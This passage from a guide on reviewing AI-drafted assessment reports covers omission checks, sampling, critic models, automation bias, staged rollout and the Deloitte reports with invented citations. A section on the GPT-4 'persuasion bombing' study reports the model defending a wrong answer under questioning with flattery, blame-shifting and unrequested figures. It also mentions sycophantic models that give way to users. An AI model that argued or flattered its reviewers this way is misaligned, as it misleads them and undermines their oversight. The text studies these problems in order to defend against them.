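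The result depends heavily on the omission check. An organisation that skips it appears to save 28 hours, which is probably the figure a manager would like to report. If the analyst takes full notes on every transcript again, the check takes 24 hours and the saving shrinks to four. If she repeats the entire manual analysis, using the model takes her 12 hours longer than working without it. Relins and Birks are therefore right about the most thorough kind of review, at least with these numbers.

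But assessors often have interview notes, which the reviewers in their argument lack. An analyst who ran the interviews herself could compare her notes with the draft in perhaps 15 minutes per interview, or three hours in total, and still save 25 hours. This kind of comparison revealed the statements missing from the merged Dutch report, though it can't reveal anything the interviewer also overlooked.

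Review time also depends on the number of claims, and generating more of them takes almost no effort. A draft with 240 claims would take 16 hours to trace instead of eight. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that better models won't remove this problem in science, because they let one person produce many more plausible papers while someone still has to verify each one. An organisation can limit the number of claims, but a model that has to fit the same interviews into 60 claims will merge more of them and drop more detail. Reviewers should therefore use some of the time saved on tracing to look for omissions.

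Citations can also make a check less accurate. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether models had answered maths and reading questions correctly. Some of the students saw highlights linking the answers to facts in the question, and the others saw the same answers without highlights. The highlights cut the average time from 62 seconds to 47. Students with highlights recognised more of the correct answers (84%, compared with 79%) but fewer of the wrong ones (55%, compared with 72%). Since most claims in a good draft are correct, highlighting could raise a reviewer's overall score while making her miss more errors. The exercises were short and the results varied a lot between students, but they are a reason to make analysts open the cited passage and read the text around it.

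An organisation should replace the invented hours with its own measurements as soon as it can. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-generated course materials at a university, recommends logging verification time and the changes made to each item, so that a decline in checking is visible. If the average check at the 400-person site falls from four minutes to 20 seconds, the calculated saving will increase, but the analyst has probably stopped reading the passages.

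### What a sample can establish

Checking only some of the claims saves time, but it can miss every unsupported one. If 6% of the 120 claims are unsupported, as in the Dutch sample, the draft contains about seven. Suppose the analyst picks 30 claims at random and checks them perfectly. If each claim has a 6% chance of being unsupported, the chance that all 30 pass is 0.94³⁰, or about 16%. If the draft contains exactly seven unsupported claims, the chance is about 13%. The first figure is higher because it includes cases where the draft contains fewer than seven.

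More often, she will find one or two. If she corrects them and stops there, about five errors will remain in the report. If she had checked all 120 claims and caught only 70% of the errors, about two would remain. So she would remove more errors by checking every claim moderately well than by checking a quarter of them perfectly. A random sample is more useful for deciding what to do next. For example, she could send the draft back or trace every claim if even one of the 30 fails.

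It is tempting to treat a clean sample as evidence that the whole report is clean. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how much evidence it provides. They imagine that a report is either clean or contains *f* unsupported claims among its *n* claims. If a reviewer checks *b* of them at random, the chance *q* that the flawed report passes is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from the *n* − *f* good ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *b* from all *n*. If *p* is the probability before the check that the report is clean, the probability after a pass is:

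*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

They call this the predictive value of a pass. If a report is equally likely to be sound or flawed before review, and a flawed report has two unsupported claims, a reviewer has to check 5 claims out of 10 to reach a predictive value of 0.8, or 40 claims out of 80. By the same formula, the analyst would need to check 60 out of 120. If the number of checks stays the same for a longer report, a flawed report is more likely to pass, so a pass is weaker evidence that the report is sound. With five checks, a flawed report of 10 claims passes 22% of the time, and one of 80 claims passes 88% of the time.

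The required predictive value depends on the stakes. If using a good report gains *V* and using a flawed one loses *L*, the organisation should accept a passing report only if the predictive value is at least *L*/(*V* + *L*). If *L* is nine times *V*, the threshold is 0.9, and the analyst would have to check 80 of the 120 claims, so she might as well check them all.

If each of the draft's 120 claims has a 6% chance of being unsupported, the chance that all of them are supported is less than one in a thousand, far below even odds. The analyst should assume that some unsupported claims will remain and ask how many, and how much damage they could do. Bańka and Chudziak's model doesn't help estimate the damage, because it gives every claim equal weight. They also assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake on a claim she checks, and they tested the model on collections of labelled claims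 instead of real reports.

### Five ways to organise the review

An organisation can arrange the review in several ways. The hours in the table are based on the same invented figures, with citations, and exclude the four hours of drafting.

| Review design | Hours | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Trace all 120 claims to their passages | 8 | Anything the draft leaves out |
| Trace a random sample of 30 claims | 2 | Most of the unsupported claims, and anything the draft leaves out |
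| Make independent notes on all 12 transcripts before seeing the draft | 24 | Whatever the analyst's own assumptions lead her to overlook |
| Have a second model criticise the draft, and check its flags | About 1 | Most omissions, and mistakes that both models make |
| Trace 40 claims that meet a definition of high risk | 2.7 | Errors in claims that look routine, and anything the draft leaves out |

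Independent notes take the most work of any design in the table, but only they give the analyst a view of the site that the draft hasn't influenced. They are most practical when there is little material. Zhang, Huang and Gao (2026), in *Workplace Chinese training in a Chinese-managed factory in Morocco*, evaluated a language course using surveys, attendance and test records, eight sets of written comments and one teacher interview. They warn that a model's suggestions can anchor researchers' interpretations, especially in small datasets, so they used the model only to organise candidate themes, which they then reviewed. An evaluator can easily read eight sets of comments and form her own view before seeing the model's output.

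Her notes won't be a fully reliable standard, though. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations because they needed reliable notes for their test of model judges. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. Their other study showed that a strict audit produces high counts, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

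#### A second model as critic

A second model is quick and fairly good at checking whether sources support claims. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that does this for the references in scientific manuscripts. It took a median of 11 minutes to process each manuscript, mostly to retrieve the references, and the manuscripts contained a median of about 60 claims. It tended to be cautious, rating 25 of 118 claims "partially supported" where a human annotator chose "supported". In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries of hospital stays.

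When errors are rare, however, many of a critic's flags will be false alarms. Suppose the critic flags six of the seven unsupported claims at the 400-person site and one in ten of the 113 supported ones. The analyst has about 17 flags to check, of which 11 are false. At four minutes each, this takes a little over an hour, far less than tracing all 120 claims. But if software deleted every flagged claim automatically, the report would lose about 11 supported claims to remove six unsupported ones. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested models as citation checkers, likewise concludes that they are worth using only where errors are common or where a person reviews the flags afterwards.

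Model critics are much worse at detecting missing facts than added or altered ones. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes in which one note was intact and the other had a single fact removed, added or altered. They tested eight ways of having a model judge the notes against the transcript. The models scored the flawed note below the intact one in 79% to 94% of pairs when content had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50%. Different wording, repeated votes and automatic optimisation of the usual prompts did not produce useful detection of omissions.

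Making the model work from the source did help, though it still missed most omissions. The model first listed the facts that the transcript established, then checked whether each one was in the note. One version of this method flagged 25% of the notes that were missing a fact and wrongly flagged 2.7% of intact ones. Another version, which did everything in a single prompt, flagged 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

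*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar weakness outside medicine. Three models reviewed lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions and caught 71% to 86% of the planted wrong entries. The two smaller models detected only 10% and 15% of the entries the researchers had removed. The largest detected 37.5%, but it also suggested more than five unwarranted additions per intact list. These were fairly small models from an older generation, so the similarity to Fox and colleagues' more recent results is more informative than the exact percentages.

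People may be less prone to this blind spot. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted errors. The similar rates don't show that the physicians caught many of either, but they are a reason to have a person check for omissions.

Software can also learn what people usually consider important. Lin and Welch (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a detector on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common, to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would include. It then lists any of those sentences that an AI-written summary doesn't cover. This takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 US cents per summary. An assessment firm with hundreds of old reports and their transcripts could try the same approach, though few firms are likely to have kept both. The detector would also learn past assessors' habits,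 so it would rarely flag the omission of contractors' fears of losing work if assessors rarely wrote about those fears.

#### Review triggered by risk

Reviewing only the high-risk claims seems sensible, and evidence about where models fail can help identify them. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that AI-written notes most often left out psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms that patients described. It suggests that clinicians focus on those areas, though a full review remains ideal. An assessment team could similarly track where its own model fails. Until it has that evidence, it might define high-risk claims as those that could change the rating, rest on a single interview or use words such as "always".

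Relins and Birks object that the stakes of an output can change with how it is used. In their example, a summary of an incident report seems routine, but a supervisor then relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. At the 400-person site, "the night shift uses the side gate" might seem too trivial to check until someone bases an evacuation plan on it. Relins and Birks add that many low-stakes uses can together change what an organisation believes about itself, and that this is very hard to audit. They would treat all uses in policing as high-stakes.

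For a report of 120 claims, an organisation can accept this objection and trace every claim, because the extra 80 take a little over five hours. It can't trace everything in a consultation with tens of thousands of responses, but it could also check a random sample of the items that its definition of high risk excluded. If reviewers find serious errors in the sample, the definition is too narrow.

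#### Choosing a combination

No design in the table covers all four checks, so the organisation has to combine designs. At the 400-person site, for example, it could trace all 120 claims, have the analyst make full notes on three transcripts, and use a source-first critic to look for omissions in the other nine. This review would take 16 hours, including two for checking the critic's flags, and the organisation would still save 20 hours.

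Suppose that one important story appears in only one transcript and the draft omits it. There is a 25% chance that it is in one of the three transcripts the analyst works through herself. If it is in one of the other nine, and the detection rates from the clinical notes apply here, the critic has a 25% to 37% chance of finding it. Even if the analyst misses nothing she reads, she and the critic together would find the story only about half the time.

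Reading all 12 transcripts once would take only four more hours and would still save 16 hours, so it is the better choice for an assessment of this size. The analyst should read them before she opens the draft and write down what she considers important as she goes. This takes no more time than reading them afterwards, and she can then compare the draft with a list it could not have influenced. With 100 interviews, reading everything would take 100 hours, and a source-first critic combined with a sample of transcripts would become much more attractive.

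## How reviewers perform in experiments and in published reports

A review plan sets out what the analyst should read, but it does not ensure that she will notice an error there and act on it. Researchers have studied whether people do so by giving them AI output that contains known mistakes.

### Automation bias and fluent prose

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. Psychologists studied it in cockpits and hospitals long before language models existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who separated complacency (coming to rely on automated advice) from bias (adopting the advice without checking it independently). They attributed both to how people divide limited attention. An analyst checking 120 claims will give most of her attention to those she expects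 to be wrong, and after 30 correct claims in a row she has little reason to expect errors in the rest.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that a biased reviewer can make. In an error of commission, she follows incorrect advice, for instance by accepting "Supervisors stop unsafe work" when the passage from interview 9 says something else. In an error of omission, she misses a problem the tool did not flag, such as the fitter's story in interview 7. People can also rely on a tool too little, often because it has given them many false alarms. An organisation should therefore want its analysts' trust in the model to roughly match the model's reliability, which is harder to teach than general suspicion.

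Fluent prose may strengthen the bias because readers treat it as evidence of accuracy. A junior colleague who writes a clear page about maintenance has probably understood the interviews, but a model can write an equally clear page whether or not the transcripts support it. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. *Trusting the Tool* cites another in which people given fluent assistance felt they understood the material well when they had learned the least. Fluent answers also tend to be long and neatly organised, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is due to fluency itself.

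Better models could make errors harder to catch. Mitchell and colleagues apply an irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system can do, the less its operator practises the skills she needs when it fails. The analyst at the 400-person site also has little to keep her alert. With seven unsupported claims among 120, and four minutes per check, she comes across one about every 70 minutes. If a better model leaves only two, she comes across one every four hours.

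### Experiments on checking AI output

Automation bias doesn't appear in every experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Many of the nine used paid online participants, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. All four studies without automation bias had domain experts do the kind of task they do at work, and three similar studies found only weak evidence of it. This is encouraging for experienced assessors, but the studies were few and also differed in other ways.

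The experiment closest to scoring an organisation is *EduPanel* (2026), which tests an AI system that rates videos of lessons. Experts saw the system's outputs, some with errors planted by the researchers, and said how much they agreed with each. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs, so they could clearly tell good outputs from bad ones, even though they missed most of the errors.

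| Type of planted error | Share that experts caught |
|---|---|
| AI score wrong by 2 points | 29% |
| AI score wrong by 3 points | 41% |
| AI score wrong by 4 points | 55% |
| False positives | 51% |
| False negatives | 40% |

The experts most often missed errors of two points. An error of two steps on the five-step culture ladder would be serious, although the comparison is rough because the scales measure different things. Experts were also somewhat worse at catching false negatives, where the AI failed to credit something that was there. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* discusses a 2026 experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos on whether teachers correct wrong AI grades, and treats unfavourable verdicts as the ones whose errors reviewers tend to overlook. If assessors have the same tendency, they may be less likely to correct a site's rating when the model has set it too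 low than when it has set it too high.

The experts also did not reliably change a rating when they noticed an error. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Their stated agreement with the AI therefore depended much more on whether it was right than their revisions did.

At the rates in this experiment, the analyst at the 400-person site would catch three of the seven unsupported claims and object to about 11 of the 113 supported ones. If she changed everything she objected to, she would do more harm than good. She can open the cited passage before she decides, which the lesson raters may not have been able to do. But those experts had far more reason to stay alert, because about a quarter of the ratings in *EduPanel* concerned planted errors, while only about 6% of the claims in her draft are unsupported.

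Two other experiments gave people AI help with checking or judgement. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), novices inspected software requirements (written statements of what a program must do) for "smells", signs of a likely defect such as vague wording. Each novice worked both with and without ChatGPT. They detected smells less accurately with ChatGPT and took about as long. They also learned less from the exercise if they used ChatGPT first. Longer inspections were not associated with better results, so the study doesn't support the idea that reviewers just need more time.

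That result suggests that a novice may do worse with a model as a second reader than alone. But the novices could use ChatGPT throughout, whereas an analyst with a second reader gets the model's comments only after finishing her own draft.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, saw advice from an AI system, and could then revise their estimates. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of an important 25% threshold. The change was right 29 times and wrong 38 times. The reported automation bias rate is 38 out of 560, or about 7%. This understates how often the experts gave way when the advice was bad, because the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was correct.

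Time pressure left the 7% unchanged but seemed to make the consequences worse, because the hurried experts' estimates were further from the truth. This finding is tentative, as too little data remained for a significance test. The experts were also judging images, so the results may not apply to text, which a tired analyst may skim in a way that has no equivalent when looking at a slide.

Expertise seems to help, but it doesn't fully protect reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts also over-rely on AI, especially slightly outside their own field. An assessor with 20 years of experience in chemical plants could be in that position the first time she assesses a hospital.

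### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

In the experiments so far, the AI gave its answer and did not respond further, but a chatbot can reply when someone questions it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and four colleagues, examined what GPT-4 wrote when BCG consultants questioned it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes the study for MIT Sloan, where Kellogg is a professor.

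The consultants worked on the Kleding case from BCG's main experiment, in which GPT-4 recommended the wrong clothing brand. They asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions and pointed out inconsistencies. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

GPT-4 typically defended its first conclusion, and did so more strongly the more the consultants pushed. At first it added statistics and other information in support of its recommendation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes this as flooding users with data and analyses they had not requested. If a consultant persisted, GPT-4 apologised, flattered her and assured her that it was being open, but kept its conclusion. Under further questioning, its replies drew on a wider range of appeals, which the researchers sorted into the three classical categories of rhetoric:

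- **Ethos (credibility):** GPT-4 apologised for errors while presenting them as minor, displayed its calculations, or shifted the blame, for example by claiming that the user had supplied no financial data.
- **Logos (logic):** it offered comparisons and precise-looking figures that fitted its original answer.
- **Pathos (emotion):** it agreed with the consultant's remarks, copied her wording and wrote about "we", as though the two were partners.

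An apology followed by a new calculation looks like a correction, even if the error remains. Suppose the analyst at the 400-person site asks the model whether supervisors really stop unsafe work. The reply might include thanks for the question, an admission that the wording could be tighter, and five more remarks about supervisors who care about safety. She would have more text supporting the claim but still not know about the fitter in interview 7.

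The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that the "entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". She attributes the behaviour to a design aimed at adoption and stickiness. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of an AI company, says developers optimise for things such as speed, user satisfaction and helpfulness, none of which is the same as truth.

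#### How many consultants took part

Walsh reports that the study included 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in the *Harvard Business Review* article *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244. The two numbers probably count different groups. The brand task in the main experiment had 373 participants in three groups, two of which used GPT-4, so around 249 people would have had access to it, which is close to 244. The 72 would then be the consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers.

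The number of prompts supports this reading. If 72 people had written all 4,339 prompts, each would have written about 60, or one every 30 seconds in a task that took about half an hour. If all 244 people wrote them, the average is about 18, which is more believable. If this inference is right, about 30% of the consultants with GPT-4 challenged its answers, and the other 70% did not, so they never received its counterarguments.

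#### What the study can support

The tactics describe what GPT-4 wrote, not what the consultants came to believe. In the main experiment, most consultants who had GPT-4 still recommended the right brand, so its advice had not persuaded them. Measuring how much harm the arguing did would require comparing consultants who argued with GPT-4 to similar consultants who checked its answer elsewhere.

Downes, a commentator on educational technology, also objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023, and he doubts that the task has a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend her approach against a professor. His doubt about the answer is fairly weak, because most consultants who worked without AI chose the brand that the researchers had designated as correct. He has a stronger point in saying that models imitate how people respond when told to "validate" an answer. A request to validate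 a conclusion can easily mean "give me your reasons", in which case a model that gives reasons has followed the instruction.

The study also covers only one task, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with a current model. Two studies from 2026 come close enough to be useful, though neither tests people who review a draft:

- Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, audited five models in everyday conversations where persuasion was not necessarily called for. The models used persuasive strategies in virtually all of them, and relied heavily on logic and quantitative evidence.
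- Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, even when the people had prepared and stood to win £1,000.

Hackenburg and colleagues traced the advantage to the amount of information the AI could produce quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. This fits the first stage of GPT-4's response to the consultants and suggests that current models can wear a reviewer down. It doesn't establish that they do so when an analyst questions a summary.

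Newer models might also err in the other direction. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that some models validate their users more often than people do. If a model gives way whenever the analyst objects, she could lead it to withdraw a correct claim. In either case, the model's reply is weak evidence of whether the claim is true, and the transcript is much better evidence.

### What happens to review when output doubles

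Experiments last about an hour, but organisations have to keep reviewing for years. The most detailed evidence on review over long periods comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within 12 months. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to the software that colleagues would normally review before the company adopts them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

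The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, according to the company's own labels. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
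| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number with no human review rose roughly ninefold, from about 11 to about 99, while the share with human review fell from about 89% to about 68%.

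The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects and give little information about how easy the code will be to maintain. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may also have read it carefully.

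These results come from one company, where developers had generous access to AI tools and chose when to start using them. Open-source projects show a broadly similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code had theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, though ideally they would get more scrutiny.

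*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect who submitted the work more than the use of AI. Among the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so AI cannot explain all of the low rate.

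#### How far software resembles assessment

Reviewers of software and of assessments both approve work they did not write, often for managers who count what gets finished. But the software company could rely on checks that an assessment firm lacks, because some faults in a program cause crashes or failed tests. If a report wrongly states that staff always report near misses, the site may receive a better rating than it deserves, and nobody will have a reason to reverse it. Stable results after a fall in human review are therefore much less reassuring in an assessment than in software.

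Interviews also limit how fast an assessment firm can grow, since a model that speeds up drafting does not shorten a 90-minute conversation. The pressure to save time would fall on the work after the interviews. In the invented example of the 400-person site, an analyst needs 40 hours per report without the model and 24 with it, of which four are drafting and 20 are checking. If her firm doubles the number of reports it originally expected from her, she has 20 hours for each and has to drop four hours of checking. The omission check is the easiest to cut because readers can't tell from the finished report whether she did it.

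### Faulty reports by Deloitte, EY and KPMG

Some published reports have contained errors that reached readers. The most relevant example is an assurance review that Deloitte wrote for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which published it in July 2025. The review examined the rules and computer system that the government uses to penalise welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist. It also attributed an invented quotation to a court judgment.

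The department published a corrected version in October 2025, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o system. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The whole contract was worth about A$440,000, which some accounts mistakenly give as the amount of the refund. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte's health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, also from 2025, had a similar fault. The Independent, a local news outlet, found citations to research papers that did not exist, some attributed to real researchers. Deloitte said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations, not to write the report. It stood by the findings and said it would correct the references.

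In 2026, EY Canada and KPMG each withdrew a report amid similar concerns. Neither report was client work, so they are weaker evidence of how firms check paid assessments before delivery. Some of the scrutiny of consultancies came from GPTZero, which sells software that detects AI-written text and so benefits when such errors make the news. That interest is a reason to check its findings, which is easy when they concern a cited reference.

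Outsiders found the Deloitte errors after publication, so any earlier checks had failed to stop them. The cases don't show whether anyone reviewed those references. A reviewer may have checked them and missed the problem, checked only the argument, or never opened the reference list. Each of these failures would need a different remedy.

The cases do not show how often review succeeds either. Newspapers do not report the invented references that reviewers delete before publication, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted reports the large firms publish. The known cases also overrepresent errors that an outsider can detect. Rudge could look for a book in a library catalogue, but he could not have checked in the same way whether a summary of confidential interviews had left out the night shift.

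A reader who finds one invented source in the Australian review has good reason to question the findings she can't check, even though bad references don't necessarily make its recommendations wrong.

### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

The best-supported countermeasure is to have the analyst reach her own view before she sees the model's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that such functions reduce over-reliance. They have limits, since the experts in the pathology experiment made their own estimates first and still abandoned some correct ones. Writing down reasons as well as an answer might help an analyst keep a sound judgement, because she can then compare her evidence with the model's, but the pathology study did not test this.

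*Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that explanations can increase over-reliance on a model's output, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link from a claim to the exact source passage meets that condition, but the model's explanation of why it gave a site a score of 4 does not.

Warnings have had mixed results. The caution in BCG's training did not protect the consultants who received it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which persistent disclaimers tended to improve reliance. Other interventions reduced over-reliance but made people take longer to decide. A reminder that stays on the screen may work better than a warning at the start of the day, although people could learn to ignore it. At the 400-person site, "three of 12 interviews support this claim" would be a more useful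 reminder than "AI can make mistakes", because it gives the analyst information about the specific claim she is reviewing.

For the persuasion problem, Walsh passes on several recommendations from the researchers:

- train staff to recognise persuasive tactics
- check facts outside the chat
- ask the model for neutral, academic answers instead of confident narratives
- run "judge agents", which are models that criticise other models' output

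The study did not test any of these recommendations. Checking outside the chat has the strongest argument behind it, because the transcript does not change when the analyst questions it and it contains the remarks that the model left out. Training seems the least promising, given what happened at BCG. Judge agents can flag unsupported claims for a person to examine, but they have the same weakness with missing facts that Fox and colleagues found in clinical notes. They may also accept what another system reports too readily.

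*The harsh verdict gets a pass* proposes requiring the AI to quote specific evidence for each unfavourable judgement. It suggests limiting this rule to verdicts with consequences, since nobody has time to check everything this way, and notes that the remedy is unproven. An assessment team could easily apply the rule to any claim that would lower a site's rating. The team should also apply it to claims that would raise the rating, because the evidence from clinical guidelines suggests that models can score documents too highly.

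Organisations can also protect reviewers' attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend software steps that deliberately slow reviewers down, training to recognise fatigue, rotation between tasks, and regular practice of the underlying skill. They draw on decades of automation research but have not tested the combination on reviewers of AI text. The software company's experience at least shows what to monitor. If an analyst completes twice as many reports but writes the same number of corrections, her manager should find out whether the drafts have improved or she has stopped reading them closely.

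To catch invented references, someone other than the author can simply look up every reference before publication and confirm that it exists and supports the sentence that cites it. Software can do much of the searching, as long as a person examines whatever it flags. This would probably have prevented the most embarrassing errors in the Deloitte reports, but it would not help with findings based on interviews.

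An organisation can test its own reviewers by planting errors, as in *EduPanel*. A colleague adds ten false claims to the draft, keeps a list of them, and removes any that the reviewer misses before the report goes out. If the reviewer catches three, the organisation knows that its review has a problem, although with only ten claims the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Planting claims in several reports would narrow the range. The planted errors should include omissions, which the colleague can create by deleting a sound finding from the draft.

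## Introducing the tool in stages

An organisation can plant errors to learn how much its reviewers catch. It also needs to know how much the model gets wrong, and introducing the model in stages lets it find out before anyone depends on the drafts. At each stage, it relies on the model a little more and measures the errors. It states in advance the condition, or gate, that it must meet before widening the use, and what would make it go back.

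Many pilots set no conditions that must be met before the tool is rolled out more widely. Suppose a consultancy lets volunteers use a model to summarise interviews for three months, then asks them whether they found it useful. Most say yes, and the firm gives the tool to everyone. The firm could not have learned from the survey how many summaries left out something important, and it had not decided beforehand what result would stop the rollout.

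Generative AI can also spread through an organisation before anyone decides to introduce it. For *Generate Value From GenAI With ‘Small t’ Transformations*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Melissa Webster and George Westerman of MIT Sloan interviewed senior managers at 21 large companies. While the companies were still considering which tools to provide, employees began using public ones such as ChatGPT without asking permission. This spread is also gradual, but an organisation can't use it to learn the error rate because it doesn't know which reports were written with a model's help.

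### Why an organisation needs its own error rates

Relins and Birks argue that evidence about general-purpose models carries over poorly from one workplace to the next. Summaries have no fixed standard of correctness, whereas a face-matching tool does the same task everywhere and everyone agrees on what a correct match is. They therefore conclude that each deployment has to generate its own evidence under operational conditions.

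The results for Consult, the government's consultation tool, suggest that a tool's performance on one task is some guide to its performance on a similar one. Its output matched reviewers' judgements about equally well on three consultations, but much less well on responses from a website campaign. An organisation may not know in advance which differences between tasks matter.

Early mistakes also do little harm. If a model misreads a transcript from an assessment that finished two years ago, someone loses a few minutes tracing the claim. The same mistake in a live report could give a hazardous site a better rating than it deserves.

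But a mistake does little harm only if someone notices it. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners who use generative AI in software engineering. One, who develops crew-planning software for airlines, found AI most valuable for recovering from disruption, where planners see the result within seconds, and least valuable for monthly planning, where feedback takes weeks. Feedback on a safety-culture rating may take years or never come, so an assessment firm has to look for errors rather than wait for them to become apparent.

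### Four stages, with gates

Suppose the firm that assesses the 400-person site does 20 assessments of this size a year. The thresholds below are invented, and another firm could reasonably choose different ones. The firm should write its thresholds down before it sees any results, and someone outside the project team should decide whether it has met them.

| Stage | What the firm measures | Gate to the next stage | When it goes back |
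|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases: the model drafts reports on five finished assessments | Claims with no source passage; important findings missing from the draft | At most 5% of claims untraceable; at least 90% of important findings present | The drafts miss either target, so the firm revises its instructions and tries fresh cases |
| Parallel run: an analyst and the model work separately on three live assessments | The same, plus which was right where they differ | The same targets, and no model error that would have changed a rating | The model makes an error that would have changed a rating |
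| Full checking: analysts check every claim in six live drafts | Errors corrected; planted errors caught; hours spent | At most 2% of claims unsupported, allowing for missed errors; at least 70% of planted errors caught | A delivered rating proves wrong, or reviewers catch under half of the planted errors |
| Sampled checking: analysts trace 40 high-risk claims and 20 random others per report | Errors among the random 20 | None | Two of the 20 are unsupported, or the model changes |

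For the past cases, the firm uses assessments that people completed without a model. Before anyone opens the model's drafts, an analyst marks the important findings in each original report. This makes the test fairer than the Dutch comparison, which counted every statement equally.

The firm should develop its instructions on other cases, or it will only learn how well they fit these five. It should also avoid published reports, which may be in the model's training data, and check that its promises to the original interviewees allow this use of their words. The Department for Transport did something similar when it ran blind tests on its consultation tool.

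A human analyst may not be able to reach a 90% target. To find out, the firm can give one set of old transcripts to a second analyst who has not seen the original report. If she includes only 80% of the important findings, the firm may want to lower the target, but it has to do so before it sees the model's results.

A parallel run uses current interviews. The analyst writes the report on the 400-person site as she always has, while a colleague runs the model on the same transcripts. Neither sees the other's result until both have finished, and only the analyst's report goes to the client. Someone then checks the transcripts to settle each important difference. If the model's draft includes the fitter's story about the risky job and the analyst's report does not, the omission counts against her. Steijn and colleagues compared their interviewers with the model in much the same way, but did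 not decide which was right.

A model that made a rating-changing error at one site in three would still have about a 30% chance of completing three parallel runs on live assessments without such an error. The firm therefore has good reason to keep checking everything at the next stage.

Full checking is the first stage at which the model's text goes into a report. The analyst reads all the transcripts and notes what matters, then opens the draft and traces each of its 120 claims. Bosch and colleagues worked similarly in their study. They used language models to summarise the interviews, reviewed and edited the summaries, and kept the transcripts as the authority for quotations and disagreements. The risks they name include drift in paraphrasing and the merging of separate claims. An organisation that wants to pass a gate would also have to count its corrections.

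The count needs adjusting for errors that reviewers miss. Suppose the analysts find 14 unsupported claims among the 720 in six reports. The rate appears to be 1.9%, which meets the 2% target. But if they caught only 70% of the planted errors and miss real errors at the same rate, the drafts contained about 20 unsupported claims, or 2.8%, and the firm should not move to the next stage.

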